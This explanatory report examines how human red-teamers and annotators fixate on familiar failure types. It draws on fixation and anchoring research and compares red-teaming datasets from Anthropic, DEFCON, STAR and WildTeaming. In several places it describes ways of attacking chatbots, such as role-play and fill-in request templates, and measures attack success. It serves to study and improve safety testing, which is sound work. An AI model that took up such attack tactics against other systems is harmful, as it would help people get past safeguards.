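# Fixation on known failure types among human red-teamers and annotators

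## What fixation and anchoring are

Developers of AI systems depend on people to find out how those systems fail. A red-teamer deliberately tries to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the failure. With a chatbot, this mostly means writing messages and watching for a reply that is harmful, false or otherwise faulty. An annotator reads a system's outputs and labels whether and how they are faulty. Both jobs involve searching for failures, and people can go wrong in similar ways when doing them.

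A search can find many failures but few failure types, which are classes of faulty behaviour with a common cause or theme. Suppose a team of red-teamers finds 500 failures in a medical chatbot, and 430 of them are wrong doses. The yield (the number of failures found for a given effort) looks excellent, but the breadth (the number of different failure types and how evenly the failures are spread over them) is poor. The developer still knows almost nothing about how the chatbot answers a suicidal user or a parent with a sick infant.

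The chatbot may really fail mostly on doses, or the first wrong dose, or a line about doses in the instructions, may have made everybody think of doses. Psychologists call this kind of unintended narrowing fixation. A related effect is anchoring, in which a first number or suggestion shifts a later estimate towards it. The classic experiments on both used puzzles, design briefs and quick estimates, mostly with students. None of them involved red-teamers or annotators, so applying their findings to a search for AI failures means inferring from one task to another.

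### Luchins's water jars

Abraham Luchins published the best-known demonstration of fixation in 1942. A solver has three unmarked jars of known capacity, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount of water by filling and pouring. In one of the problems in DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units, or B − A − 2C.

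Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*, describe how Luchins typically set ten such problems in a row. Solvers practised one long sequence of pourings on the first five, all of which it solved. The next two, the critical problems, could be solved by either that sequence or a shorter one. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the practised formula works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does A − C (23 − 3 = 20). The vast majority of solvers kept using the long formula.

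The extinction problem came next, and the formula fails on it. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for instance, B − A − 2C gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Many practised solvers declared the problem insoluble. A comparison group who had seen no other problem solved it quickly, which suggests that the problem itself was not hard. Two more critical problems followed, and slightly more of the practised solvers used the shorter method than before.

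Psychologists call this state a mental set, or the Einstellung effect, after the German word that Luchins used. A red-teamer's situation resembles the critical problems more than the extinction problem. A solver who uses B − A − 2C on a critical problem gets the right answer and no hint that a better method exists. A red-teamer may likewise have a favourite tactic, meaning a general method for provoking failures. As long as the tactic works, each success confirms it, and those successes don't show what other tactics would have found. Neroni and colleagues point out that in experiments of this kind, the habit can start from a solution that the solver reached alone, without an outside example.

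Luchins claimed, without systematic evidence, that practice beyond a single problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this claim on 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems before the critical ones. The table gives the percentage of students in each group.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
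|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both critical problems | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong and that flexibility falls steadily as practice grows. Their first row of results partly supports him, though, because a single practice problem cut use of the short method from 76 to 22 per cent. Performance on the extinction problem declined more slowly. Nearly everyone could still find the short method when the long one failed after up to ten practice problems, but fewer than half could after forty. Some theories predict a recovery at high levels of practice, because an automatic method frees attention for reflection, but no recovery appeared within forty problems. With 81 students in six groups,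 each percentage is based on few people, so the general trend is more reliable than any single step in it.

In *Einstellung defused*, participants who worked with real jars at a sink persisted with the practised rule significantly less than those who solved the problems on paper. Expertise does not prevent fixation, since researchers have found mental sets even in expert chess players.

### Duncker, Jansson and Smith

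Karl Duncker, whose work appeared in English in 1945, studied a related block he called functional fixedness, in which a person who knows an object by its usual function fails to see that it could serve another. For example, someone who needs a weight for a pendulum may overlook a pair of pliers on the table because they think of pliers as a tool for gripping.

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith drew on both lines of work to ask whether engineers who design products experience a similar effect, which they named design fixation. Neroni and colleagues argue that it resembles mental set more than functional fixedness, because the designer already knows the function and fails to imagine a new structure for it. A red-teamer also has a fixed aim, which is to make the system fail, and needs new ways to achieve it.

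Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, summarise Jansson and Smith's experiments. Student designers, each working alone, had to produce ideas for a bicycle rack that mounts on a car, a measuring cup for the blind, or a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. They all received a written brief, and some also received a picture of an existing solution. Jansson and Smith chose solutions with deliberate flaws, such as features that contradicted the brief. A student who copies a good feature may have recognised it as good, but copying a flaw is hard to explain as good judgement.

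EdrawSoft's *Design fixation* (2023), a reader's outline of the 1991 paper, is a weak source but gives specific numbers. It lists 31 senior mechanical engineering students in the measuring-cup experiment, 15 in the control group and 16 in the group with the example. For the bicycle rack, Jansson and Smith counted each person's designs and noted how many mounted on top of the car, used suction cups or had railings for the tyres. For the coffee cup, they counted the designs that would leak and those with straws or mouthpieces. Another experiment used 13 professional engineers from the structural design department of a large company in Texas.

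People who had seen the example used its features more often than the control group did. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) reports that this held for four design problems and for both experienced designers and students. It held even for plainly faulty features. The copying persisted when Jansson and Smith told participants to avoid particular features of the example.

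Two studies by Chrysikou and Weisberg cast doubt on that last result. In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (2003), they gave the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems to 89 undergraduates at Temple University and asked them to think aloud as they worked. A control group got standard instructions, a second group saw the flawed example with a description of its elements, and a third saw it with an instruction to avoid its problematic elements. Across five measures of similarity to the example, the second group showed clear fixation compared with the other two. The instruction removed the effect. Their larger study, *Following the wrong footsteps*, also found that instructions weaken fixation, including in people who did not think aloud. Different researchers have therefore observed the copying, including in people with no design training, but whether it resists instructions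 is disputed. Later reviews pool many more experiments with examples, but whether the examples helped or harmed overall is a separate question.

### Why people repeat what they have seen

Researchers agree more about the copying than about its cause. One explanation is that the example is fresh in memory, so it comes to mind each time the designer looks for an idea and blocks ideas that are harder to retrieve. Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that this is enough, since experimenters choose their examples somewhat arbitrarily and a given example may not be that memorable. They think it more plausible that an example, like Luchins's practice problems, changes how the designer sees the problem as a whole. If so, showing two or more quite different examples should be enough to prevent the copying.

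Another possibility is that people borrow without noticing. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia when someone reproduces an idea they saw earlier and believes it is new. This would explain why people copy even flaws, since they don't check the source of an idea that seems to be their own. Perttula and Liikkanen object that the evidence comes mostly from tests after the session, in which people try to recall where each idea came from, and that an example a designer saw minutes ago is a different case. They also cite experiments in which people conformed less to the examples when they paid closer attention to the sources of their ideas, for instance because the examples stayed in view.

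Copying can also be conscious. A designer working on a complicated device breaks it into parts, works on one and takes the rest from an existing solution. The result repeats features of that solution even though the designer has made progress. Red-teamers do something similar when they reuse an attempt that worked and change one element.

Participants may also take a picture in the brief as a hint about the kind of answer the experimenter wants. Crilly and Cardoso list this among the unsolved problems of method, since an example may lead participants to guess what the study is about. People who see an example often record fewer ideas, and researchers usually read this as fixation. But an annotated sketch also shows how much detail an answer should have, and detail takes time. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (2018), Vasconcelos, Neroni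 and colleagues reanalysed three studies. In two of them, people without an example produced more ideas, and more ideas in words alone, while people with one elaborated theirs further. A long, polished sample attempt in a red-teaming guide could lower the number of attempts in the same way, without narrowing what red-teamers can think of.

The explanation that matters most for method is that the repeated features are simply common ideas. If 40 per cent of the people who saw a cup with a straw go on to draw a straw, this doesn't show that the example influenced them if 40 per cent of a control group draws one too. Perttula and Liikkanen add that common ideas can also affect measures of variety. People usually produce common ideas first and rarer ones later. If the example already contains a common idea, the people who saw it can no longer contribute that idea as their own, but the control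 group can. The group with the example then scores lower on variety for purely statistical reasons.

In an earlier experiment by Perttula and Liikkanen, half the participants received examples at the start and half after twenty minutes. Those who received them early covered fewer categories of solution. Blocked memory would produce the same result, so the experiment could not settle the question. In their next experiment, with sixteen senior engineering students, they looked for a pattern that would settle it. The statistical explanation would fit better than unconscious copying if examples reduced variety but the people who saw them did not use the example's categories more often or build more on earlier ideas.

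The effect of an example also depends partly on its familiarity. *Effects of examples on the results of a design activity* (Purcell and Gero, 1992) found no effect from pictures of unfamiliar designs. Among pictures of equally familiar designs, it found both fixation and greater variety. Perttula and Liikkanen likewise found the most copying when the examples held common ideas. The failure types in a red-teamer's instructions tend to be familiar, so they are the most likely to cause fixation and also the most likely to have come up without any instructions.

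A control group can rule out the explanation that the copied ideas are simply common ones, at least for the rate of copying. It cannot separate the other explanations, because blocked memory, unnoticed borrowing, deliberate reuse and compliance would all produce more copies than the control group makes. A plain instruction worked in the Temple experiments, which counts somewhat against blocked memory, because people who cannot think of other ideas should not be able to produce them just because someone asks. This is weaker evidence against unnoticed borrowing, since a warning about the example may make people check where their ideas come from. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer wording would help red-teamers who misread the task, but it would do less for those who cannot think of anything else.

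### Anchoring

Fixation affects what comes to mind, while anchoring affects how a person judges something already in front of them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Participants could see that the number was random, and a reward for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

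The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time to multiply only the first few numbers and had to guess upwards from there, and both groups adjusted far too little. Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring in general as insufficient adjustment from a starting value.

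Red-teamers are more prone to fixation because they mostly think of things to try, and annotators are more prone to anchoring because they mostly judge, but both groups can do either. A red-teamer who rates the severity of a failure may anchor on the previous rating. An annotator who has spent a week marking invented references can fixate on them, and so check the references in a manipulative reply and pass it because manipulation never came to mind. If instead the software had already filled in the label "no fault" and the annotator moved only a little way from it, that would be anchoring. Hiding the label until the annotator has judged would remove the anchor, but an annotator thinking only of references would still miss the manipulation.

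### Staying with a weakness on purpose

A red-teamer may also return to the same failure type by choice. A tester who finds that the medical chatbot gets doses wrong might spend two days on doses to learn which drugs are affected and to give the developer enough cases to test a repair. The tester is exploiting a productive weakness, which can be the right use of the time. Crilly and Cardoso argue similarly that a narrow search saves designers effort, and that reuse may be wise in fields such as aerospace, where every change adds cost and risk. They also cite creativity research on a "persistence pathway", in which people work through a small area systematically and reach original ideas only after discarding the obvious ones. Partway through, this process might look like fixation.

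A tester who chose to focus on doses and one who never thought of another subject can produce logs of 200 attempts that look identical. To tell such people apart, Crilly and Cardoso suggest asking them to think aloud or interviewing them afterwards, and watching what they do when they learn of an area they hadn't explored. A red team could ask testers to write a line on why they are staying with a failure type while they are still working on it, before anyone questions the choice.

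Crilly and Cardoso name this kind of confusion as one of their main complaints about the research. Jansson and Smith defined fixation as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Some later researchers require that the effect be harmful, and others only that it be unintended. In experiments, nearly all researchers measure fixation by the repetition of features from an earlier solution, often without checking whether the repetition was unintended. This measure would also count a designer who copied deliberately, which Jansson and Smith's definition excludes. Crilly and Cardoso also list twenty related concepts from other fields, including confirmation bias, the sunk cost effect and premature commitment, and note that design researchers seldom connect their work to them.

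They are just as cautious about professional practice. The typical experiment gives students about an hour to sketch first ideas for an open-ended problem. The evidence from working life is mostly anecdotal, such as the story that Rolls-Royce engineers kept the geometry of steam turbine blades for too long when they developed gas turbines. Nobody has documented what data support such stories or whether the engineers would agree with them. The paper reports a one-day workshop of researchers in Delft, so its criticisms are arguments from inside the field and don't measure how often studies go wrong.

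Crilly and Cardoso also propose a remedy, a sentence with four blanks for what the person fixated on, the cause, the evidence and the effect. For the medical chatbot, the completed sentence might be "The testers fixated on wrong doses because of a worked example in their instructions, as shown by a higher share of dose failures than among testers who never saw the example, so nobody tried questions about infants." Someone who has only the 430 wrong doses can fill in only the first blank.

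## Checking whether a search has clustered

Good records of a search can help supply the other missing details. Anthropic, an AI company, published some of the fullest early records. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, people in the United States paid to do small tasks online. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant, tried to make it say something harmful, and rated the success of the attempt from 0 to 4. The instructions listed a few example topics but let workers choose their own.

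Some workers wrote a request template with two blanks and made many attacks by filling them with different words, with little thought about whether the new versions were useful. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more per hour if they worked faster. Ganguli and colleagues blame this incentive for the templates, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. They paid 17 workers from a second platform by the hour, but a comparison with so few people would be weak.

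To find out what the attacks were about, reviewers read 1,000 transcripts, about 3 per cent of the collection, and gave each one up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the rarer tags. "Other" was also common, so the tag list had gaps. Ganguli and colleagues had built the list from published lists of harms and from the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data, so it was less likely to include a failure type that nobody had thought of.

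About 50 workers also made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so their habits could have shaped the whole collection. Ganguli and colleagues checked that these workers hadn't distorted the main results, but those results concern how hard different models were to attack, not the spread of topics.

The researchers found two gaps only because they looked beyond the crowd's attacks. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet no worker tried to obtain harmful code. Staff who tested the models informally also succeeded with role-play, a tactic missing from the published data. Noticing what a search missed requires a source outside its own results, which show only where the search concentrated.

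### The effective number of types

A plain count of failure types says little about clustering, because a type with one find counts as much as a type with 430. The effective number of types corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of each type:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Suppose the 500 failures of the medical chatbot consist of 430 wrong doses and ten failures in each of seven other types. The plain count of types is eight. Wrong doses have a share of 0.86 and each other type has a share of 0.02. The squares of these eight shares add up to 0.742, so the effective number of types is 1/0.742, or about 1.3. If the same 500 failures were spread evenly over the eight types, the effective number would be 8.

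The sum of squares is also the chance that two finds drawn at random have the same type. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, uses one minus this sum, known as the Gini-Simpson index, to check whether a few easy categories dominate a search. Squaring makes small shares tiny, so the index hardly reacts to rare types. *ASPIRE* therefore also reports an entropy-based measure. A human red team could report the plain count of types for the same reason.

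The plain count has to come from samples of equal size, because a longer search will usually find more types even if the searchers are no more inventive. *AutoPI* (2026), which covers another automated system, applies this rule. The system builds its attacks from a fixed list of techniques, so scoring the results against that list could make them look more varied than they are. To avoid this, the developers labelled each successful attack by what it actually contained, and added a measure of variety that doesn't use the list. A human team that works through ten listed harms and then grades its coverage on those ten could overestimate its variety in the same way.

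### Four sets of dialogues in the same clusters

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted four sets of dialogues by content. The first was a sample of Anthropic's attacks. The second came from a public red-teaming contest at DEFCON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. The third, the STAR set, came from the researchers' own exercise, in which red-teamers received newly filled-in instructions for each task. The fourth contained real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because the system behaved badly.

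A language model turned each dialogue into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for dialogues with similar content. The UMAP algorithm reduced each list to two numbers, so that every dialogue became a point on a map. Another algorithm then repeatedly joined neighbouring groups of points until 20 clusters remained. Weidinger and colleagues had chosen 20 in advance to keep inspection by hand manageable. Two reviewers labelled every cluster, and a third helped settle the two labels they disagreed on.

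The table gives the percentage of each set in twelve of the clusters, including the three largest from every set.

| Cluster | Anthropic | DEFCON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 16.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Crime, malicious use | 15.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Refusals, AI training | 3.4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 11.0 |
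| Personal and financial data | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Passwords, account security | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| Racism | 2.0 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| Medical, wellness | 3.7 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Advice, recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |
| Image analysis, software | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Unable to respond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
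| The other eight clusters together | 30.7 | 39.8 | 35.7 | 22.1 |
| **Effective number, all 20 clusters** | **8.3** | **10.3** | **7.4** | **7.3** |

The STAR paper gives only the number of dialogues in each cluster. The percentages and effective numbers were calculated from those counts for this report. For example, the largest cluster in Anthropic's data holds 797 of 3,767 dialogues, a share of 0.212, which is 0.045 when squared. The squared shares of all 20 clusters add up to 0.1205, so the effective number of clusters is 1 ÷ 0.1205, or 8.3.

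Weidinger and colleagues say in their text that STAR has "low clustering", but the caption to their map calls its clustering similar to that of the other exercises. The effective numbers fit the caption better, since STAR is slightly more concentrated than either of the other two. Much of this concentration was deliberate. The organisers paid particular attention to hate speech and stereotypes, and the clusters on bias and racism hold 42 per cent of the dialogues. The paper better supports its claim that the organisers controlled where the dialogues clustered.

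DEFCON has the highest number, 10.3, but this may reflect the variety of the challenges more than the variety of what participants thought of. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations across 21 set challenges. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists information integrity, privacy and societal harm as the contest's themes. Clusters on passwords and on personal or financial data hold a quarter of the DEFCON dialogues. A maths cluster holds another 9 per cent, against 0.2 per cent or less in the other two exercises, which looks like the result of a set task.

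### The failures that red-teamers rarely looked for

The cluster on advice and recommendations contains 30 per cent of the dialogues that users flagged, but 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's dialogues, 0.4 per cent of DEFCON's and 1.3 per cent of STAR's. Adding the clusters on software and images and on replies in which the system couldn't respond raises the share to 49 per cent of the flagged dialogues, but the combined share is still at or below 1.3 per cent in each exercise.

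The effective number doesn't show this. STAR and the flagged dialogues have almost the same score, 7.4 and 7.3, but very different contents. Combining the three exercises doesn't help much either. Advice makes up only 0.8 per cent of the pooled dialogues, although their effective number of 15.4 suggests excellent breadth.

A measure of overlap does reveal the problem. It compares each cluster's share of one data set with its share of the other, and adds up the smaller shares. Two sets spread identically across the clusters would score 100 per cent. Compared with the flagged dialogues, Anthropic's data score 30 per cent, DEFCON's 45 and STAR's 31. The calculation needs a second set of data from people who weren't part of the search, which can be hard to get.

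One likely reason for the gap is that red-teamers think of themselves as attackers, so they miss failures that involve no attack, such as bad advice given to someone who asked for help. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, notes that most safety research assumes an adversarial user and overlooks systems that fail by accident. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says red teaming aims to give a view of the system's entire "harm surface", and testing with these omissions falls well short of that.

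But the comparison has serious weaknesses. The four sets come from different systems with different interfaces. For instance, STAR's red-teamers could not upload documents, which may explain part of the gap in software and images. The exercises also had different aims, and their sets include failed attempts, while every flagged dialogue contains something a user objected to.

User complaints also leave out some failures, since someone who wanted dangerous instructions and received them has no reason to flag the conversation. Advice may top the list because people ask for it so often, even if the system seldom gets it wrong. The 30 per cent is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often advice fails.

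Finally, these clusters group dialogues by topic, so two medical dialogues may involve different tactics and failures. Weidinger and colleagues warn that differences in writing style may also have affected the map. A different number of clusters would change the effective numbers, so the order of 7.3, 7.4 and 8.3 means little. The gap between 30 per cent and about 1 per cent is much harder to attribute to these limitations. A developer who saw such a gap should test ordinary requests for advice. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends field testing alongside red teaming, and notes that members of the public may find failures that experts don't anticipate.

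### The chance that the next find is new

The Good-Turing estimate seems to indicate what a search would still turn up, which would help someone decide whether to continue it. It estimates the chance that the next find will be a new type by dividing the number of types found exactly once by the total number of finds. If a team has 200 finds and 12 types appear only once, that chance is roughly 12 ÷ 200, or 6 per cent.

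The estimate comes from removing each find in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the other 199. For 12 of the 200 finds it doesn't, so each of these would have been new to a team that had only the rest. The estimate assumes that the next find will come about in the same way as the earlier ones.

*STADS* (2018) traces the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes and applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from beta testers, who try software before its release. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate of the chance of meeting an unseen bug was 29.3 per cent after 25 reports, and the true chance was 27.7 per cent. After 100 reports, both figures were about 0.6 per cent.

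They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, and on average it was slightly too high. But it fell below the true value in 47 per cent of their simulated samples with 25 reports, so a team with few finds can't rely on its 6 per cent as a ceiling.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress that the meaning of the estimate depends on who or what does the sampling. In fuzzing, it describes what the program's input generator would hit next, and with reports from ordinary users, what the next user would encounter. In red teaming, it describes what the same people would find with the same habits, instructions and pay. The estimate is therefore misleading as a measure of what remains undiscovered in the system.

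The STAR counts show how large the error can be. Only one cluster, maths, contains exactly one STAR dialogue, so the estimated chance that the next dialogue falls in a new cluster is 1 ÷ 3,976, or 0.03 per cent. Yet two clusters contain no STAR dialogues, and they hold 19 per cent of the dialogues that users flagged. The estimate may be accurate for the next STAR dialogue, given the instructions and the ban on uploads, but it would be badly wrong as a forecast of what users would complain about.

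Fixation makes the estimate look better. If the team with 200 finds goes back to a type it already knows and collects 200 more examples, the estimate drops from 6 to 3 per cent, although nobody has looked anywhere new. Templates have the same effect because they add many finds from one idea. Deleting duplicates from the log has the opposite effect. Every type then appears once, and the estimate is 100 per cent however long the search has run, so the calculation needs the raw finds. Because a low result may reflect fixation, it is a reason to change the people or the method before stopping.

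### Tactics that users invented

The STAR clusters can't show whether red-teamers keep using the same tactics, but an older comparison in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) can. The researchers took 16,854 adversarial requests from two public logs of chatbot conversations, whose users had no instructions to break the system. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 requests, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for these and new tactics. After merging tactics with similar definitions, they had 5,688.

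Only 66 tactics turned up in 500 requests from HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Anthropic released its red-teaming data. Those requests combined 1.8 tactics on average, compared with 6.3 for the users' requests.

The samples are very unequal, so 5,688 against 66 exaggerates the difference, but some difference remains after a rough correction. New tactics become rarer as a collection grows, so an average sample of 500 user requests should contain at least its proportional share of the 5,688, about 169, which is still two and a half times as many as 66. Equal samples would matter even more in another comparison from the same paper, where a collection of 666 ready-made attack templates yielded 510 tactics.

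The selection of requests also favoured the users. *WildTeaming at Scale* kept only requests that came from conversations flagged by a moderation filter and that drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training. HH-RLHF also includes clumsy attempts that failed, so the comparison is between users who had some success and a more mixed group of paid workers. The result suggests that paid red-teamers missed many tactics known to the public in 2024, but it can't show whether fixation was the cause. It also doesn't address the gap in advice, because these users were mostly trying to get something harmful.

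### Why success rates don't settle the matter

Many red-teaming exercises report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. This rate does not measure variety. *OpenRT* (2026) tested automated attack methods and scored each for variety. One method succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2 but scored only 0.17 for variety, while the most varied methods scored above 0.7. Another method, more varied than the first, succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts. A person who repeats one reliable trick would likewise have a high success rate and low variety.

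Success rates from different exercises are hard to compare, even as measures of yield, partly because researchers count successes differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) discusses a published comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent. The winning method got 392 replies to each request, of which the researchers judged the most promising one, while the rival got a single reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one harmful reply 98 per cent of the time. Much of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the number of tries.

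The choice of test requests can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test a ban on political activities. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A developer can learn little about safety from a high success rate on such requests.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The expected measured rate is the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus the judge's false-alarm rate times the share of attempts that did not succeed. In one example, half of all attempts truly succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases on each. The measured success rate is still 60 per cent for one system and 46 per cent for the other, because the judge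 makes different kinds of error on them.

An earlier version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), advised researchers generally not to compare success rates across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows a comparison if the rates are valid measures of comparable quantities. It exempts red teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists, since one good example is enough.

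Annotators' errors can also distort how broad a search appears. Suppose a chatbot gives equal numbers of wrong doses and manipulative replies, and annotators recognise 90 per cent of the wrong doses but only 30 per cent of the manipulation. Wrong doses will then look three times as common as manipulation. Annotators also differ over what counts as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the Anthropic attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before attributing a cluster to the red-teamers, it is worth having new annotators recheck a sample of the attempts that the first ones marked harmless.

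### What caused the cluster

A real cluster can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Habit | Keep the pay, instructions and system the same, and compare individuals. Habit is likely if each person keeps returning to a different type. |
| Pay | Assign people at random to payment per attempt or per hour for the same task, and compare the spread of types. |
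| Instructions | Give randomly chosen groups different example topics, or none, and see whether their finds follow the topics. |
| A real weakness of the system | Assign equal numbers of attempts to every type and compare the failure rates. |

Checking for a real weakness requires counting unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose the medical team made 2,150 attempts on doses and 80 on infants, and the chatbot failed on 430 and 20 of them. The failure rates are 20 and 25 per cent. Doses fill the log because people asked about them so often, and the chatbot may be at least as weak on infants. In the Anthropic sample, non-violent unethical behaviour had a higher success rate than the other four common tags, so workers evidently didn't choose those four just because they worked best.

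Comparing testers with each other will miss a habit they all share. If every tester thinks of doses first, their attempts will all cluster there, and the cluster will look like a weakness of the system. Making the same number of attempts on every failure type would expose this too, as long as the list includes the neglected types.

A few very active workers can also make a search look more clustered than it is. A simple check is to draw the same number of attacks from each worker and recalculate the effective number. If it rises sharply, the cluster came mainly from the most active workers. Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers to briefly describe their plan before each attack, and these descriptions may show whether a worker stayed with one type on purpose.

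Causes can also combine, as when a worker hits on a template by habit and keeps it because it pays. To separate habit from pay, a team could randomly assign its searchers to four groups, pairing each form of pay once with free choice and once with a fixed limit on repeats of one type. Few teams will have the time for this. A quicker precaution is to log every attempt with its result, who made it, what they had read beforehand and how they were being paid. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards without such detailed records, and a list of successes alone is not enough for any of the checks in the table.

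## Writing instructions that widen the search

The instructions are usually the easiest of these causes to change. An organiser can leave the search open or assign every red-teamer a target, and there are good arguments for both.

Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to make the AI "behave badly" and to be creative about it. The best argument for such an open instruction is that organisers can assign only the failures they have already thought of. An open instruction also lets an experienced tester follow a hunch.

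The argument for assigning targets is that people choose poorly when they pick their own. Weidinger and colleagues think that red-teamers drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewarding them for easily recognised harms makes this worse. Collecting more attacks would cost more and might not help, because many people can exploit the same weakness. This is their interpretation of earlier exercises, and they didn't measure the drift themselves.

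Instructions also vary in how open they are. Two of Anthropic's four example topics were stereotypes about other cultures and help with something illegal. Both subjects became common in the data, but without a comparison group that saw no example topics, it is impossible to tell whether the examples made them common.

### How STAR assigned its tasks

STAR used parameterised instructions, which a program fills in anew for each conversation. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers used them to produce 8,360 dialogues with a proprietary chatbot. Each task had up to five parts.

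| Part of the task | Example | Who or what set it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to break | Do not help people obtain goods or services that cause physical harm | Random draw |
| Level of adversariality | Low, medium or high | Random draw |
| Use case | Looking for information, or entertainment | Random draw |
| Topic | Any subject on which the chatbot might break the rule | The red-teamer |
| Demographic group | Black women | Random draw, for hate speech and stereotypes only |

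Red-teamers had to choose a topic before they began, and could ask for random suggestions if they had no ideas. At the most adversarial level, they could try anything to make the chatbot break the rule. The organisers encouraged 10 to 15 turns, but the red-teamers decided when to stop, and the average was 16.4. They then recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other. Recording other violations matters because a red-teamer with a narrow target can still find a different failure.

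The random draws also let the organisers compare failure rates across combinations. Weidinger and colleagues found that the chatbot's tendency to produce stereotypes depended on race and gender together, and that it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men. People who choose their own targets might not produce enough dialogues about each combination to show this.

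The number of dialogues needed for such comparisons grows quickly. A team that wants 50 dialogues for each combination of four racial groups and two genders needs 400. If it adds five age groups and still wants 50 for every combination, it needs 2,000. It could instead spread the original 400 over the age groups, but then it couldn't say much about any single combination.

### Whether STAR widened the search

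The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the assigned groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom the organisers couldn't recruit enough participants. This is good evidence that people follow such assignments, but because the organisers chose the groups in advance, it doesn't show that the red-teamers found anything outside them.

Weidinger and colleagues base their wider claim of better coverage on a map of four sets of dialogues, in which STAR was about as clustered as the other exercises. They also argue, more modestly, that open instructions did not produce broader coverage than their detailed ones. Anthropic's data fit this second argument reasonably well. The DEFCON contest, which Weidinger and colleagues also class as open-ended, is a poor test of it because the contest gave participants set challenges.

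Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running an experiment, so the exercises differed in much more than their instructions. A fair test would randomly give half of one pool of red-teamers open instructions and the other half assigned targets, and keep the chatbot, pay and hours the same. The organisers could then count the failure types that each half found.

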